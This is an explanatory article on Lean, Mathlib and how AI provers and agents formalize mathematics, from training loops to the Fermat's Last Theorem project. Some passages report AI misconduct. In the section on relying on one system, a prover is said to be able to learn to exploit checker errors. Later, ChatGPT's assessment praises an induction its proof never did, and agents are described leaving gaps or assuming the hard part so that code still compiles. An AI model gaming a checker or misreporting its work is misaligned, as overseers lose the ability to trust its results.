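# Lean, Mathlib and the institutions of formal mathematics as infrastructure for verifying AI output

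## What Lean and Mathlib are and how a proof is checked

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. People use a proof assistant to write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks the proofs mechanically. Other well-known proof assistants include Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (formerly Coq), but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. Mathlib is the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, built by a largely volunteer community.

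A formal proof is much longer than a journal proof because it leaves no step for the reader to supply. According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. People did that work by hand, but AI systems now do much of this kind of work. Using AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language is called autoformalization. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45% of them with some Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses how much a reader can conclude from such code, which depends on what exactly Lean checks.

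### Statements as types, proofs as programs

A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement, which is the code that expresses the claim, and a proof, which is the code that establishes it. Lean represents both using the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which a statement is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. Programmers know types as labels, such as "whole number" or "list of words", that stop a program from adding a number to a word. In Lean, `2 + 2 = 4` is also a type, and its members are its proofs.

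A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that some number has a property is a pair consisting of the number and a proof that it has the property. Checking a proof means checking that a program has the right type, which is routine for a computer. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares a theorem to a function whose type is the statement and whose body is the proof. Anyone who uses the theorem later needs only the statement.

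Most mathematicians learn set theory as their foundation, and type theory looks foreign to them. Hales points them to a 1997 paper by Werner that translates each theory into the other, if the set theory includes extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

### One theorem, from typed code to verdict

The official Lean textbook includes a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. In the style of most present-day Lean code, it looks like this:

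```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨i + j, by rw [hi, hj, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number `n` to be even if there is some `k` with `n = 2 * k`. (`Prop` is Lean's type of statements.) The theorem takes two numbers, `m` and `n`, along with a proof `hm` that `m` is even and a proof `hn` that `n` is even. Its conclusion, after the colon, is that `m + n` is even. The hypotheses and conclusion make up the formal statement, and everything after the first `by` is the proof.

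This proof consists of tactics, which are commands that build part of a proof automatically. The tactic `obtain` unpacks `hm` into a number `i` and a proof `hi` that `m = 2 * i`, and then does the same for `hn`. With `exact` the user offers the final answer, the number `i + j`, together with a proof that `m + n` is twice that number. The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", finds this last proof by substituting equals for equals:

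```
m + n = 2 * (i + j)              the goal
2 * i + n = 2 * (i + j)          after hi
2 * i + 2 * j = 2 * (i + j)      after hj
2 * i + 2 * j = 2 * i + 2 * j    after Nat.mul_add
```

`Nat.mul_add` is the distributive law, which Lean's own library already contains. Both sides now agree, and `rw` finishes the proof because everything equals itself.

So far Lean has checked nothing in the strict sense. The part of Lean called the elaborator reads the file, runs the tactics and translates the result into a much smaller core language in which nothing stays implicit. A plain `0` in the source, for instance, becomes `@OfNat.ofNat Nat (nat_lit 0) (instOfNatNat (nat_lit 0))`. Some of this is guesswork. Given a proof that `g 0 0 = 0`, a user might want to conclude that some `x` satisfies `g x x = x`, or that some `x` satisfies `g x 0 = x`, and the elaborator has to pick the right reading from the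 context. It ends with a proof term, a single expression in the core language. For the theorem above, the term has roughly this shape, with the rewriting cut down to its result:

```lean
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm (fun i hi =>
    Exists.elim hn (fun j hj =>
      Exists.intro (i + j) (… : m + n = 2 * (i + j))))
```

Lean passes this term to the kernel, the small part of the system that decides whether a proof is valid. The kernel computes the type of the term and compares it with the statement. The rule `Exists.intro` takes a number and a proof that the number has some property, and gives a proof that such a number exists. Here the number is `i + j` and the property is that doubling it gives `m + n`, so the supplied proof must have the type `m + n = 2 * (i + j)`, which it does. The term therefore proves that `m + n` is twice some number. The kernel replaces `IsEven (m + n)` with its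 definition, which matches the type of the term, and accepts the theorem. In the editor, a blue double check mark appears in the margin.

If the user had typed `i * j` instead of `i + j`, the goal would contain no sum inside a product, so the distributive law would not apply and `rw` would fail with an error. Even if a bug made `rw` report success, it would still have to produce a term, and the kernel would detect that the term's type did not match.

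### What nobody has to trust, and what somebody still has to read

Lean has a separate kernel check proofs because the elaborator and the tactics are large, complicated programs that change often, and users can add their own tactics. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because every tactic has to produce a term for the kernel to check. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, makes the same point about proof-writing programs of any complexity.

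A language model is another program of this kind. However it finds a proof, the kernel's check is just as reliable as it would be for a proof written by a person.

Users have to trust the kernel, so its developers keep it small. It implements only the rules of the core language and leaves the elaborator to infer details the user omitted. The official kernel is written in C++, and the Lean manual lists independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself, so checking a proof with one can reveal a mistake in another.

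A person also has to read the statement being proved. The elaborator translates statements as well as proofs, and in principle it could get one wrong. A participant in the Lean Community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, the record of the Lean users' forum, considers this extremely unlikely to matter, since the mistranslated statement would have to pass the type check and still be provable in the way the user expected. Human error is a more realistic worry. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that asserts `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` for all natural numbers with `n ≥ 3`. It compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any purported proof of it, but Lean doesn't warn the user that this is the wrong statement. No kernel can test whether a statement is faithful, that is, whether it means the same as the informal claim it stands for.

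### Axioms and sorry

An axiom in Lean is a constant that a user declares to have a certain type without constructing it. If the type is a statement, the axiom counts as a proof of that statement. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms, which Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the manual, lists by name:

- `Classical.choice` gives an element of any type that has one (a form of the axiom of choice).
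- `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

Users can add their own axioms, but the kernel cannot check whether these are consistent with the existing ones. If a user adds an axiom asserting `False`, they can use it to prove that 2 = 5, and the kernel will accept the proof.

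Lean also uses an axiom for the placeholder `sorry`, which a user types in place of a step they cannot yet prove. The axiom, called `sorryAx`, fits any type. This helps with drafting, because someone can state twenty lemmas, leave all their proofs as `sorry`, and check whether the main theorem would follow. Lean prints a warning at each declaration that contains a gap, but not at later theorems that cite it, so a theorem with no warning can still depend on a gap several files away. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. For a finished proof, the list must not include `sorryAx`.

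### Mathlib

Almost everyone who proves a substantial theorem in Lean imports Mathlib instead of starting from the axioms. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2019) presents Mathlib as an effort to build a "unified library" of mathematics. Any result in it can use any earlier result, from any field. Hales gives the example of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which later proofs cite by name, so nobody has to prove it again.

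This works because the whole library shares its definitions. Mathlib has one standard definition of the real numbers and registers them as a metric space, a normed space and a topological space, among other things, so a theorem about all metric spaces applies to the reals with no further work. Separate projects that each defined the reals in their own way could hold just as many theorems and be far less useful. Mathlib's declarations (theorems, definitions and the like) are densely linked. *TheoremGraph* (2026), a map of dependencies in 25 Lean libraries, counts 351,397 declarations in Mathlib and 9.3 million links between them, or about 27 links per declaration. Asher and Pellegrino find that the median theorem depends on a chain of 15 references, counting only those within its own area of the library.

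Mathlib's contributors also state things as generally as they can. For example, its calculus covers the p-adic numbers, an alternative to the reals that number theorists use (Lean Community, *Mathlib's values*). This generality makes the library harder to write for but easier to build on. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. At research level, Buzzard says it still lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups.

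Contributors propose changes to Mathlib as pull requests, which wait for review until a maintainer, someone with the authority to merge changes, accepts them. A proof must pass the kernel, but that alone is not enough for acceptance. The community's slogan is that zero `sorry`s is "a starting point, not an end point".

Counts of Mathlib's size vary with what people count. The earliest figure below, from The mathlib Community, leaves out blank lines and comments. The next, from the Lean Community's *2021* year-end review, covers every line in the repository. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) counts only lines. The newest count, by Asher and Pellegrino, is lower than Hales's partly because it includes only declarations that an author wrote. It leaves out aliases and the many theorems that Lean generates automatically, for example by turning a theorem about multiplication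 into one about addition.

| Date | Lines of code | Theorems and definitions | Contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 140,085 | 34,168 declarations | 73 | The mathlib Community |
| End of 2021 | 745,259 | 72,847 theorems, 24,861 definitions | 209 | Lean Community |
| August 2025 | 1.9 million | – | – | Baanen and colleagues |
| October 2026 | 2.5 million | nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions | over 700 | Hales |
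| November 2026 | 2.36 million | 254,173 author-written declarations | – | Asher and Pellegrino |

### From Microsoft Research to the Lean FRO

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 and released version 0.1 in June 2014. According to the Lean manual, he wanted to combine the trust that a small kernel allows with the convenience of automatic solvers. Microsoft agreed to make the software open source. The first versions were mainly C++ libraries for other programs to call, and mathematicians took little notice.

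That changed with Lean 3, which came out in January 2017 and let users write new tactics in Lean itself. That summer the developers moved much of the core library out of Lean's own repository, and that code became the base for Mathlib. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, both at Carnegie Mellon University, led the project at first. Its documentation, focus on classical mathematics and live chat on Zulip attracted more people, many with a background in pure mathematics, which was unusual for a proof assistant.

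Lean 3 was still written in C++, which limited what users could change. De Moura's team began a rewrite in 2018 and released Lean 4.0 in September 2023, with about 90% of the system written in Lean. Lean 3 code did not run on Lean 4, so in 2023 the Mathlib community ported its entire library of over a million lines with help from Lean's developers. Lean 4 checks a version of Mathlib that is 50% larger in less time than Lean 3 needed for the original. The developers plan no further rewrites.

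In mid-2023 de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization, or Lean FRO, a philanthropically funded nonprofit that has developed Lean since. (The manual dates the launch to July; Breitner (2025), in *Report from the FRO*, dates it to August.) Mathlib's own community still runs it, outside the new organisation.

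## Why AI theorem proving settled on Lean

Most leading AI systems for formal proof now write Lean. But any proof assistant can check a proof mechanically, and the first language models that proved theorems used older systems such as Metamath and Isabelle. The move to Lean is easier to understand given that developers use a proof assistant both to check finished proofs and to train their models on the results of millions of checks.

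### How a prover learns from Lean

An AI prover is a system that searches for formal proofs. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a small one with public data, code and weights. Its design follows AlphaProof, a much larger prover from Google DeepMind. The training works like this:

1. The model starts with human work. It reads 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of text on mathematics and code, then about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Each step pairs a goal with the tactic its author used.
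2. The system draws a formal statement from a collection of about 97,000, which AI translated from ordinary mathematics.
3. The model sees the open goal and proposes several tactics. Lean runs each one immediately and returns either an error or the goals that remain.
4. A search procedure picks the next goal to work on, using the model's own estimate of how far each goal is from a finished proof.
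5. When no goals remain, the statement has a proof. The system prunes unneeded tactics, stores the proof and trains the model on it, along with some of the human steps.
6. The cycle restarts with another statement. Statements that the model proves every time, or has never proved, come up less often.

In the earlier theorem about even numbers, the first goal is `IsEven (m + n)`. If the model outputs `obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := hm`, Lean accepts the tactic and returns the same goal with `m = 2 * i` as a new hypothesis. If the model uses a lemma that does not exist, Lean returns an error and the search drops that branch.

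Kripner and Straka ran this loop for 45 hours on a machine with eight GPUs and two more machines running Lean. They tested the resulting prover on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition and course problems, half of them reserved for final tests. It solved 50.8% of the test problems with up to 16 attempts per problem.

Other provers write a whole proof before Lean checks any of it. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the result of Lean's check as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Developers can adapt an ordinary language model to write whole proofs with little extra machinery, but the model has to infer the goal after each tactic, while NanoProof gets that information from Lean.

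### Why a reliable checker makes sampling useful

Most attempts at a hard proof fail, but a failed attempt wastes only computing time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 2% chance per attempt has a 28% chance of finding a proof within 16 attempts, 73% within 64 and over 99% within 256.

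Sampling many proofs only helps if something can pick out the correct ones. Suppose a judge less reliable than Lean, such as a language model reading proofs in English, accepted every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. If 2% of 10,000 attempts were correct, it would accept 200 correct proofs and 98 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. On a harder problem, with one correct proof in 10,000, it would accept that proof and about 100 wrong ones. More sampling would not change these proportions. If the accepted proofs were used for training, the model would learn from the wrong ones too.

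Kripner and Straka ran into a version of this problem when the program that passed tactics to Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs. They corrected the program, and they also export every finished proof as an ordinary Lean file and check it again.

Real attempts are not independent, because they come from one model. If its first ten attempts fail because it lacks the key idea, the next ten will probably fail too. An average success rate doesn't show this. A model might average 2% per attempt across a benchmark because it has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. With 64 attempts per problem, it would solve about 46% of the benchmark, instead of the 73% expected if it had a 2% chance on every problem, and more attempts could never take it past 50%.

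Published scores also flatten as the number of attempts grows. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover, solved 88.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), lists 92.6% for the same prover with 1,024 attempts and a self-correction step. The score rose by 4.5 percentage points with self-correction and 32 times as many attempts.

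Developers can get more out of each attempt by making the attempts differ. In NanoProof, the model proposed the same tactic more than once at 32% of the points where the search branched. When Kripner and Straka forced the model to vary the first token of each tactic, its score on the validation problems rose by two percentage points under a small search budget.

Another option is to feed Lean's error messages back to the model so it can repair its proof. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models up to 32 rounds of repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of a subset of miniF2F. Two cheaper models had competitive scores and cost less than a cent per correct proof.

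### From Mizar and Metamath to Lean

Researchers combined machine learning with formal libraries long before large language models. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) dates his first experiments with feedback between learning and proof search to 2005. In 2018 his group trained neural networks to translate ordinary mathematics into the language of Mizar, a proof assistant with a library built over decades.

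In 2020, OpenAI researchers presented GPT-f, a language model that wrote proofs in Metamath. A Metamath proof spells out every substitution and a small verifier checks it, so a language model needs little supporting software to produce one. GPT-f found shorter proofs of some known theorems, and according to Jiang and colleagues, 23 of these proofs were added to Metamath's main library.

Draft, Sketch and Prove (2022) used Isabelle. A language model turned an informal proof into a formal outline with gaps, and automated provers filled the gaps. Isabelle suited this approach because it already had Sledgehammer, a tool that selects relevant facts from the library, sends them to external provers and tries to rebuild the result as an Isabelle proof. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search, also from 2022, worked in both Metamath and Lean 3 and solved 41% of the miniF2F test problems.

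AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, worked only in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that a shortage of human-written proofs had held back machine learning in formal languages. The company therefore trained its Gemini model to translate about a million problems into formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Even a mistranslated problem is useful practice for a prover, because Lean can check a proof of the formal statement as written. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaProof's general training used 80 million problems. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof also trained on variations it generated until it found a full solution.

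For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems into formal language by hand so that AI systems could attempt them. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including one that only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in its own symbolic language. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

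Other developers soon followed with their own provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 63.5% of the miniF2F test set in August 2024, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 243 of its 244 problems in July 2025. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver from the start-up Axiom and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition. Numina-Lean-Agent is a general coding agent with access to Lean and search tools, and its developers gave it no special training in proof. Both systems write their proofs in Lean. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) finds that the start-up systems Aristotle and Gauss also use Lean, as do prominent 2026 proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic.

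### What gave Lean its lead

AI developers probably came to Lean mainly because of Mathlib and the people around it, and network effects now keep them there. Lean's logic and design seem to matter less. Its main rivals all date from the 1990s or earlier, and most have some of the features people credit for Lean's success. Most of the comparison below comes from Jiang and colleagues.

| System | Logical basis | Main library | Language for extending the system | Tools, datasets and early AI work | miniF2F version |
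|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 | Dependent type theory | Mathlib, a single library | Lean | LeanDojo, LeanTree | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | Higher-order logic | Standard library, plus an archive of separate developments | Standard ML | LISA, IsarStep | Partial |
| Rocq | Dependent type theory | Several, including Mathematical Components | OCaml | CoqGym | Statements only, since 2025 |
| HOL Light | Higher-order logic | Library that comes with the system | OCaml | HOList | Partial |
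| Metamath | Set by the user, usually set theory | set.mm, a single database | None (outside programs search for proofs) | Holophrasm, GPT-f | Yes |
| Mizar | Set theory | Mizar Mathematical Library, a single library | None | Mizar-to-LaTeX corpus | No |

Lean, Mizar and Metamath each have a unified library, but Lean's Mathlib stands out for also covering modern mathematics broadly. Isabelle has a great deal of mathematics too, but much of it is in separate developments whose definitions may not be compatible.

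Shared definitions can make proofs much shorter, as work in Isabelle shows. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents formalized a topology textbook. The agents wrote their own definitions instead of using the library's, and their proof of Urysohn's metrization theorem took 1,196 lines. An earlier proof by Mulligan and Paulson, which built on the library, took 275. Some of the difference comes from the agents' failure to break up a long proof, but Bryant and colleagues attribute it mainly to the earlier proof's use of the library. Mathlib also provides training data for AI developers, including the human proof steps from which NanoProof learned.

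Lean 4's second advantage is that it is a full programming language. Developers can use it to write tools that inspect goals, run tactics or change the syntax. Kripner and Straka relied on this to build LeanTree, which breaks Mathlib's proofs into small steps for training. The same flexibility also made their work harder, because people combine and nest tactics in many ways. LeanTree could not reliably convert 9.53% of Mathlib's tactic proofs.

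Lean's rivals are programmable too. HOL Light's tactics, for example, are OCaml programs. Developers can also adapt an older system to AI. *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) proposes a simpler proof language for models that work in Isabelle.

LeanDojo (2023) made it much easier to train models on Lean. It records the goal before each tactic in Mathlib and the earlier theorems the tactic uses, and it lets outside programs run tactics in Lean. LeanDojo also introduced ReProver, a prover trained on this data that looks up relevant theorems before proposing each step. With only 299 million parameters, ReProver solved 26.5% of the miniF2F test problems on the first attempt. The LeanDojo team also ported miniF2F to Lean 4. But Rocq and HOL Light had comparable tools years earlier, in CoqGym and HOList, and miniF2F began with versions in several systems,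 so data tools and benchmarks can't explain Lean's initial lead.

Lean's community may be a better explanation. Lean's popularity with mathematicians suited AI companies, which wanted to prove mathematical theorems. Google DeepMind credits nine people as Lean experts on AlphaProof and says the system would not have been possible without the contributors to Lean and Mathlib. Rocq and Isabelle also have active users, but many of them verify software. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) attributes Lean's popularity in AI research to its large body of formal mathematics and its active community, but does not test this explanation.

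Lean also had good timing. Mathlib finished its move to Lean 4 in 2023, when language models could already write code and companies were looking for ways to train them on mathematics. Isabelle could have met the same need. *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023) describes ALEXANDRIA, a research project that used Isabelle to formalize everything it attempted, including results by the Fields medalists Roth and Gowers. If language models had matured ten years earlier, before Mathlib existed, developers might well have settled on one of the older systems.

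Once Lean was ahead, each new project gave the next one a reason to use it. Researchers want to compare their results, and *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025) notes that this is hard when each proof assistant has its own datasets. That paper used language models to translate the MiniF2F benchmark's statements into Rocq. Most newer benchmarks don't include other systems, and all nine from 2025 and 2026 in Jiang and colleagues' table use only Lean 4. The code and data from such work make Lean more attractive to other researchers, regardless of its original merits.

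### Topology in an obscure system

AI agents running on general-purpose models have written a large amount of formal mathematics in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant that barely appeared in the models' training data. This is evidence against the idea that Lean won because it is better suited to AI. In late November 2025, Urban had the agents start formalizing Munkres's *Topology*, a standard textbook, in Megalodon, which is based on set theory. By January 4, 2026, they had written 160,000 lines, about 130,000 of them in the previous two weeks.

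The method needed little special software. A coding agent, mostly running ChatGPT 5.2, edited one large file and checked it with Megalodon, which printed nothing if the file was correct. The agent could leave gaps in proofs and fill them later, much as Lean users do with `sorry`. Whenever it stopped, a script prompted it to reread a file of rules and continue. Urban estimates that this happened between 1,000 and 2,000 times in the two weeks. The subscription cost about $100 for that period, although a tool that priced the model's usage gave much higher figures.

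The agent proved several major theorems, but not always efficiently. Its proof of the main step of the Tietze extension theorem, which extends a continuous function from part of a space to the whole, took 10,369 lines. The proof in Munkres's textbook uses facts about limits of functions that the book covers only later, so the agent at first worked out 12 terms of an infinite series one by one. After almost four hours, it abandoned this approach and developed the missing theory.

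The amount of accepted code can also be misleading. Munkres proves that the product of finitely many connected spaces is connected, but Urban's formal version, `finite_product_connected`, covers only two spaces. ChatGPT's assessment, which Urban prints with a warning that it may contain errors, still praises its "correct induction on finite products".

Bryant and colleagues, including Urban, then completed the book's chapters on general topology in Isabelle. In 24 active days, their agents wrote 85,472 lines and proved 806 results with no gaps and no human-written code. The main proof of Tietze's theorem took 324 lines, though the whole section, including supporting lemmas, took 3,597. The model was the same as in Megalodon, so Isabelle's library and automation probably account for much of the saving. Automation also caused trouble, because the agents kept calling general-purpose tactics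 that searched for minutes without result. This stopped when the researchers told them to outline each proof first and leave the gaps to Sledgehammer.

Urban predicts that autoformalization may become easy "regardless of which proof assistant is used". The two projects support this prediction for textbooks. A capable model can learn an unfamiliar system from a short library and feedback from the checker, without years of prior AI work in that system. Research mathematics is a harder test because a proof may depend on whole fields that a small library lacks. Mathlib still gives Lean an advantage there, but other systems could in principle catch up if AI can write libraries with little effort.

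### The risks of relying on one system

If almost everyone uses Lean, a mistake in its logic or in a common Mathlib definition can affect many results at once. Separately written Lean kernels help catch programming errors, but they implement the same rules and usually check proofs that use the same definitions. A second proof in Isabelle would rest on a different logic, library and kernel, but few AI projects produce one. The risk is greater in training than in ordinary use, because a prover that makes millions of attempts can find an error by chance, be rewarded for using it and learn to exploit it.

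Developers also depend on Lean's release schedule and its capacity. When Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof, 5,529 of the roughly 102,500 statements in their chosen collection did not work with their version of Lean. Very large projects strain the system. According to Asher, Anthropic's 2026 formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem takes about five and a half hours to build on a machine with 96 processor cores. Checking it with Lean's comparator, a tool for verifying submitted proofs, takes another 15 hours and up to 300 GB of memory. If Lean cannot handle even larger projects, most of the field will face the same delay.

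Moving to another system would take a lot of work, though AI is making it easier. *ITPEval* (2026) tests translation in all 12 directions among Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. On theorems from real libraries, the best model translated only 36 of 696 proofs (5.2%) on its first attempt. Agents that can keep retrying do far better. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents moved CompCert, a verified compiler for C, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. An earlier port of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs, took a large group several years. Both projects moved work into Lean, partly to use Mathlib.

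## How AI systems translate mathematics into Lean, and how much they have translated

Autoformalization starts from a paper or a textbook, so the AI has to write the definitions and statements in Lean as well as the proofs. When an AI prover attempts a benchmark problem, by contrast, someone has already stated the problem in Lean. Hales considers 2026 the year autoformalization became practical.

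### From a textbook to working Lean code

AutoformBot, a system from Meta, formalizes whole textbooks by treating each one as a software project. It runs many copies of a language model, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, as agents that can edit files, search Mathlib and run Lean (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, 2026). A single attempt by one model would not get far, because the leading models of early 2026 typically failed at first to write even a 20-line proof of a standard result, though they eventually succeeded with enough time and tools.

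First, a script lists every statement in the book that needs a formal version. An agent called the orchestrator then arranges the statements in a graph that shows which depend on which. Agents start on a theorem only after the definitions it uses are ready.

A poorly chosen definition can cause trouble many chapters later. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a system that decides how to represent each concept in a logic textbook before any agent writes Lean. For instance, a logical formula can be represented as a piece of data in Lean or as a Lean statement. Only the first choice lets agents state theorems about all formulas at once, such as the theorem that a proof system never proves anything false.

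Once the statements exist, agents can prove them in any order. Here is a toy plan that builds on the earlier theorem `even_add_even`:

```lean
theorem even_mul (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) : IsEven (m * n) := by
  sorry

theorem even_squares (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m * m + n * n) :=
  even_add_even _ _ (even_mul m m hm) (even_mul n n hn)
```

Lean already accepts the proof of `even_squares`, because checking it requires only the statement of `even_mul`. Meanwhile, another agent can work on the `sorry`. It might try this:

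```lean
  obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := hm
  exact ⟨i, by rw [hi]⟩
```

Lean rejects the attempt and reports that the goal `2 * i * n = 2 * i` remains. The left side has an extra factor of `n`, so the agent offers `i * n` instead of `i` and adds a lemma that moves the brackets:

```lean
  exact ⟨i * n, by rw [hi, Nat.mul_assoc]⟩
```

Now the proof compiles. Most of an agent's work consists of this kind of repair, on much harder goals.

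In AutoformBot, each worker edits its own copy of the project. A reviewer agent inspects code that compiles, and approved code goes into the shared version. If an attempt fails, another agent writes notes on what went wrong, and the next worker must read them before starting. Rammal and colleagues gave this job to separate agents because the orchestrator's answers got worse as its conversation grew over dozens of rounds. Slides from Meta (2026) describe two other common failures. Some agents keep trying the same proof strategy, and others give up as soon as they find the library lacks something they need.

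Lean code can compile even if a worker has left a `sorry` in a helper lemma or assumed the hard part of a theorem in its hypotheses. AutoformBot therefore traces what each result depends on, and three language models grade every statement and its proof. Network Intelligence Research Center's *Scaling Automated Formalization of Mathematics* reports a 71% success rate across 26 textbooks. But under Rammal and colleagues' rules, a gap in the proof of a lemma from the book counts only against that lemma, and a theorem that cites it can still count as a success. If the 71% follows these rules, the share of theorems that are fully proved, including every lemma they rely on, may be lower.

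### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It fills 129 pages and relies on a great deal of earlier research that Mathlib lacked. Kevin Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem, with funding from 2024 to 2029. In that period the project aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced a complete formal proof that its Claude agents had written in 11 days.

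Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each unit of work is a card, which holds one theorem statement and eventually its proof. An agent can prove a hard theorem by citing other cards that nobody has proved yet, just as `even_squares` cites `even_mul`. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean can check one proof without recompiling the others. It also stores an English description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse existing results.

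Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the work. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes commented on priorities, but they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The AI agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects, including Buzzard's.

The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step estimated at "weeks" took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an agent had already proved the hard part in another form.

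False lemmas were a bigger danger, since an agent could spend days looking for a proof that does not exist. Other agents usually checked each statement before work on it began, but some errors got through. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The lemma relied on the claim that if two maps f and g become equal after multiplication by r, then f = g. This fails when f and g differ by a point P with rP = 0, because multiplying by r removes the difference.

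At about 10 pm on August 17, the last open card closed and Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved. One agent advised the team to call it "proved on prove2me" until a separate check was complete. Prove2Me had compiled each card's proof separately, so two cards that cited each other could both pass even though neither had a real proof. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single Lean project, which rules out such loops. Lean's comparator confirmed the statement and reran the whole proof through the kernel. A separately written kernel, nanoda, also accepted the proof.

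Buzzard wanted to see the code compile before making any claims about it. He recounts on Xena that he put it in a sandbox on his own machine, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and the machine quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where it compiled. Few mathematicians have such a machine, so most will have to rely on someone else's build. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

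### From single theorems to reference works

A year earlier, projects were much smaller and needed more human help. In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Hales calls this a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to guide the AI whenever it got stuck.

By March 2026, a system described in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) had formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics in a week, using 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents. The paper estimates that this cost no more than the salaries of a team of human experts. AutoformBot followed in May, and its output, the ATLAS library, covers 26 textbooks in analysis, algebra, topology, combinatorics and probability.

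The start-up Axiom then took on two much larger subjects. On October 27 it released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of code, but Buzzard finds that only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions a reader needs to check.

A week later, Axiom released a formalization of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry with about 7,500 pages. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* calls the result the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. The Stacks Project suits autoformalization unusually well because each result has a permanent label and each proof cites the labels of the results it uses. Much of the plan for the formalization therefore existed before the agents started.

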